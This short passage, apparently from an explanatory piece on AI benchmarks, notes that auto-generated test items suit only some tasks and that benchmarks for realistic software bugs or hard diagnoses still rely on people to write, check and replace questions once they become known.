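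The compromise also works only for tasks that a program can generate. Nobody has a formula for realistic software bugs or difficult diagnoses, so benchmarks in these areas still depend on people to write and check the questions and to replace them when they become known.
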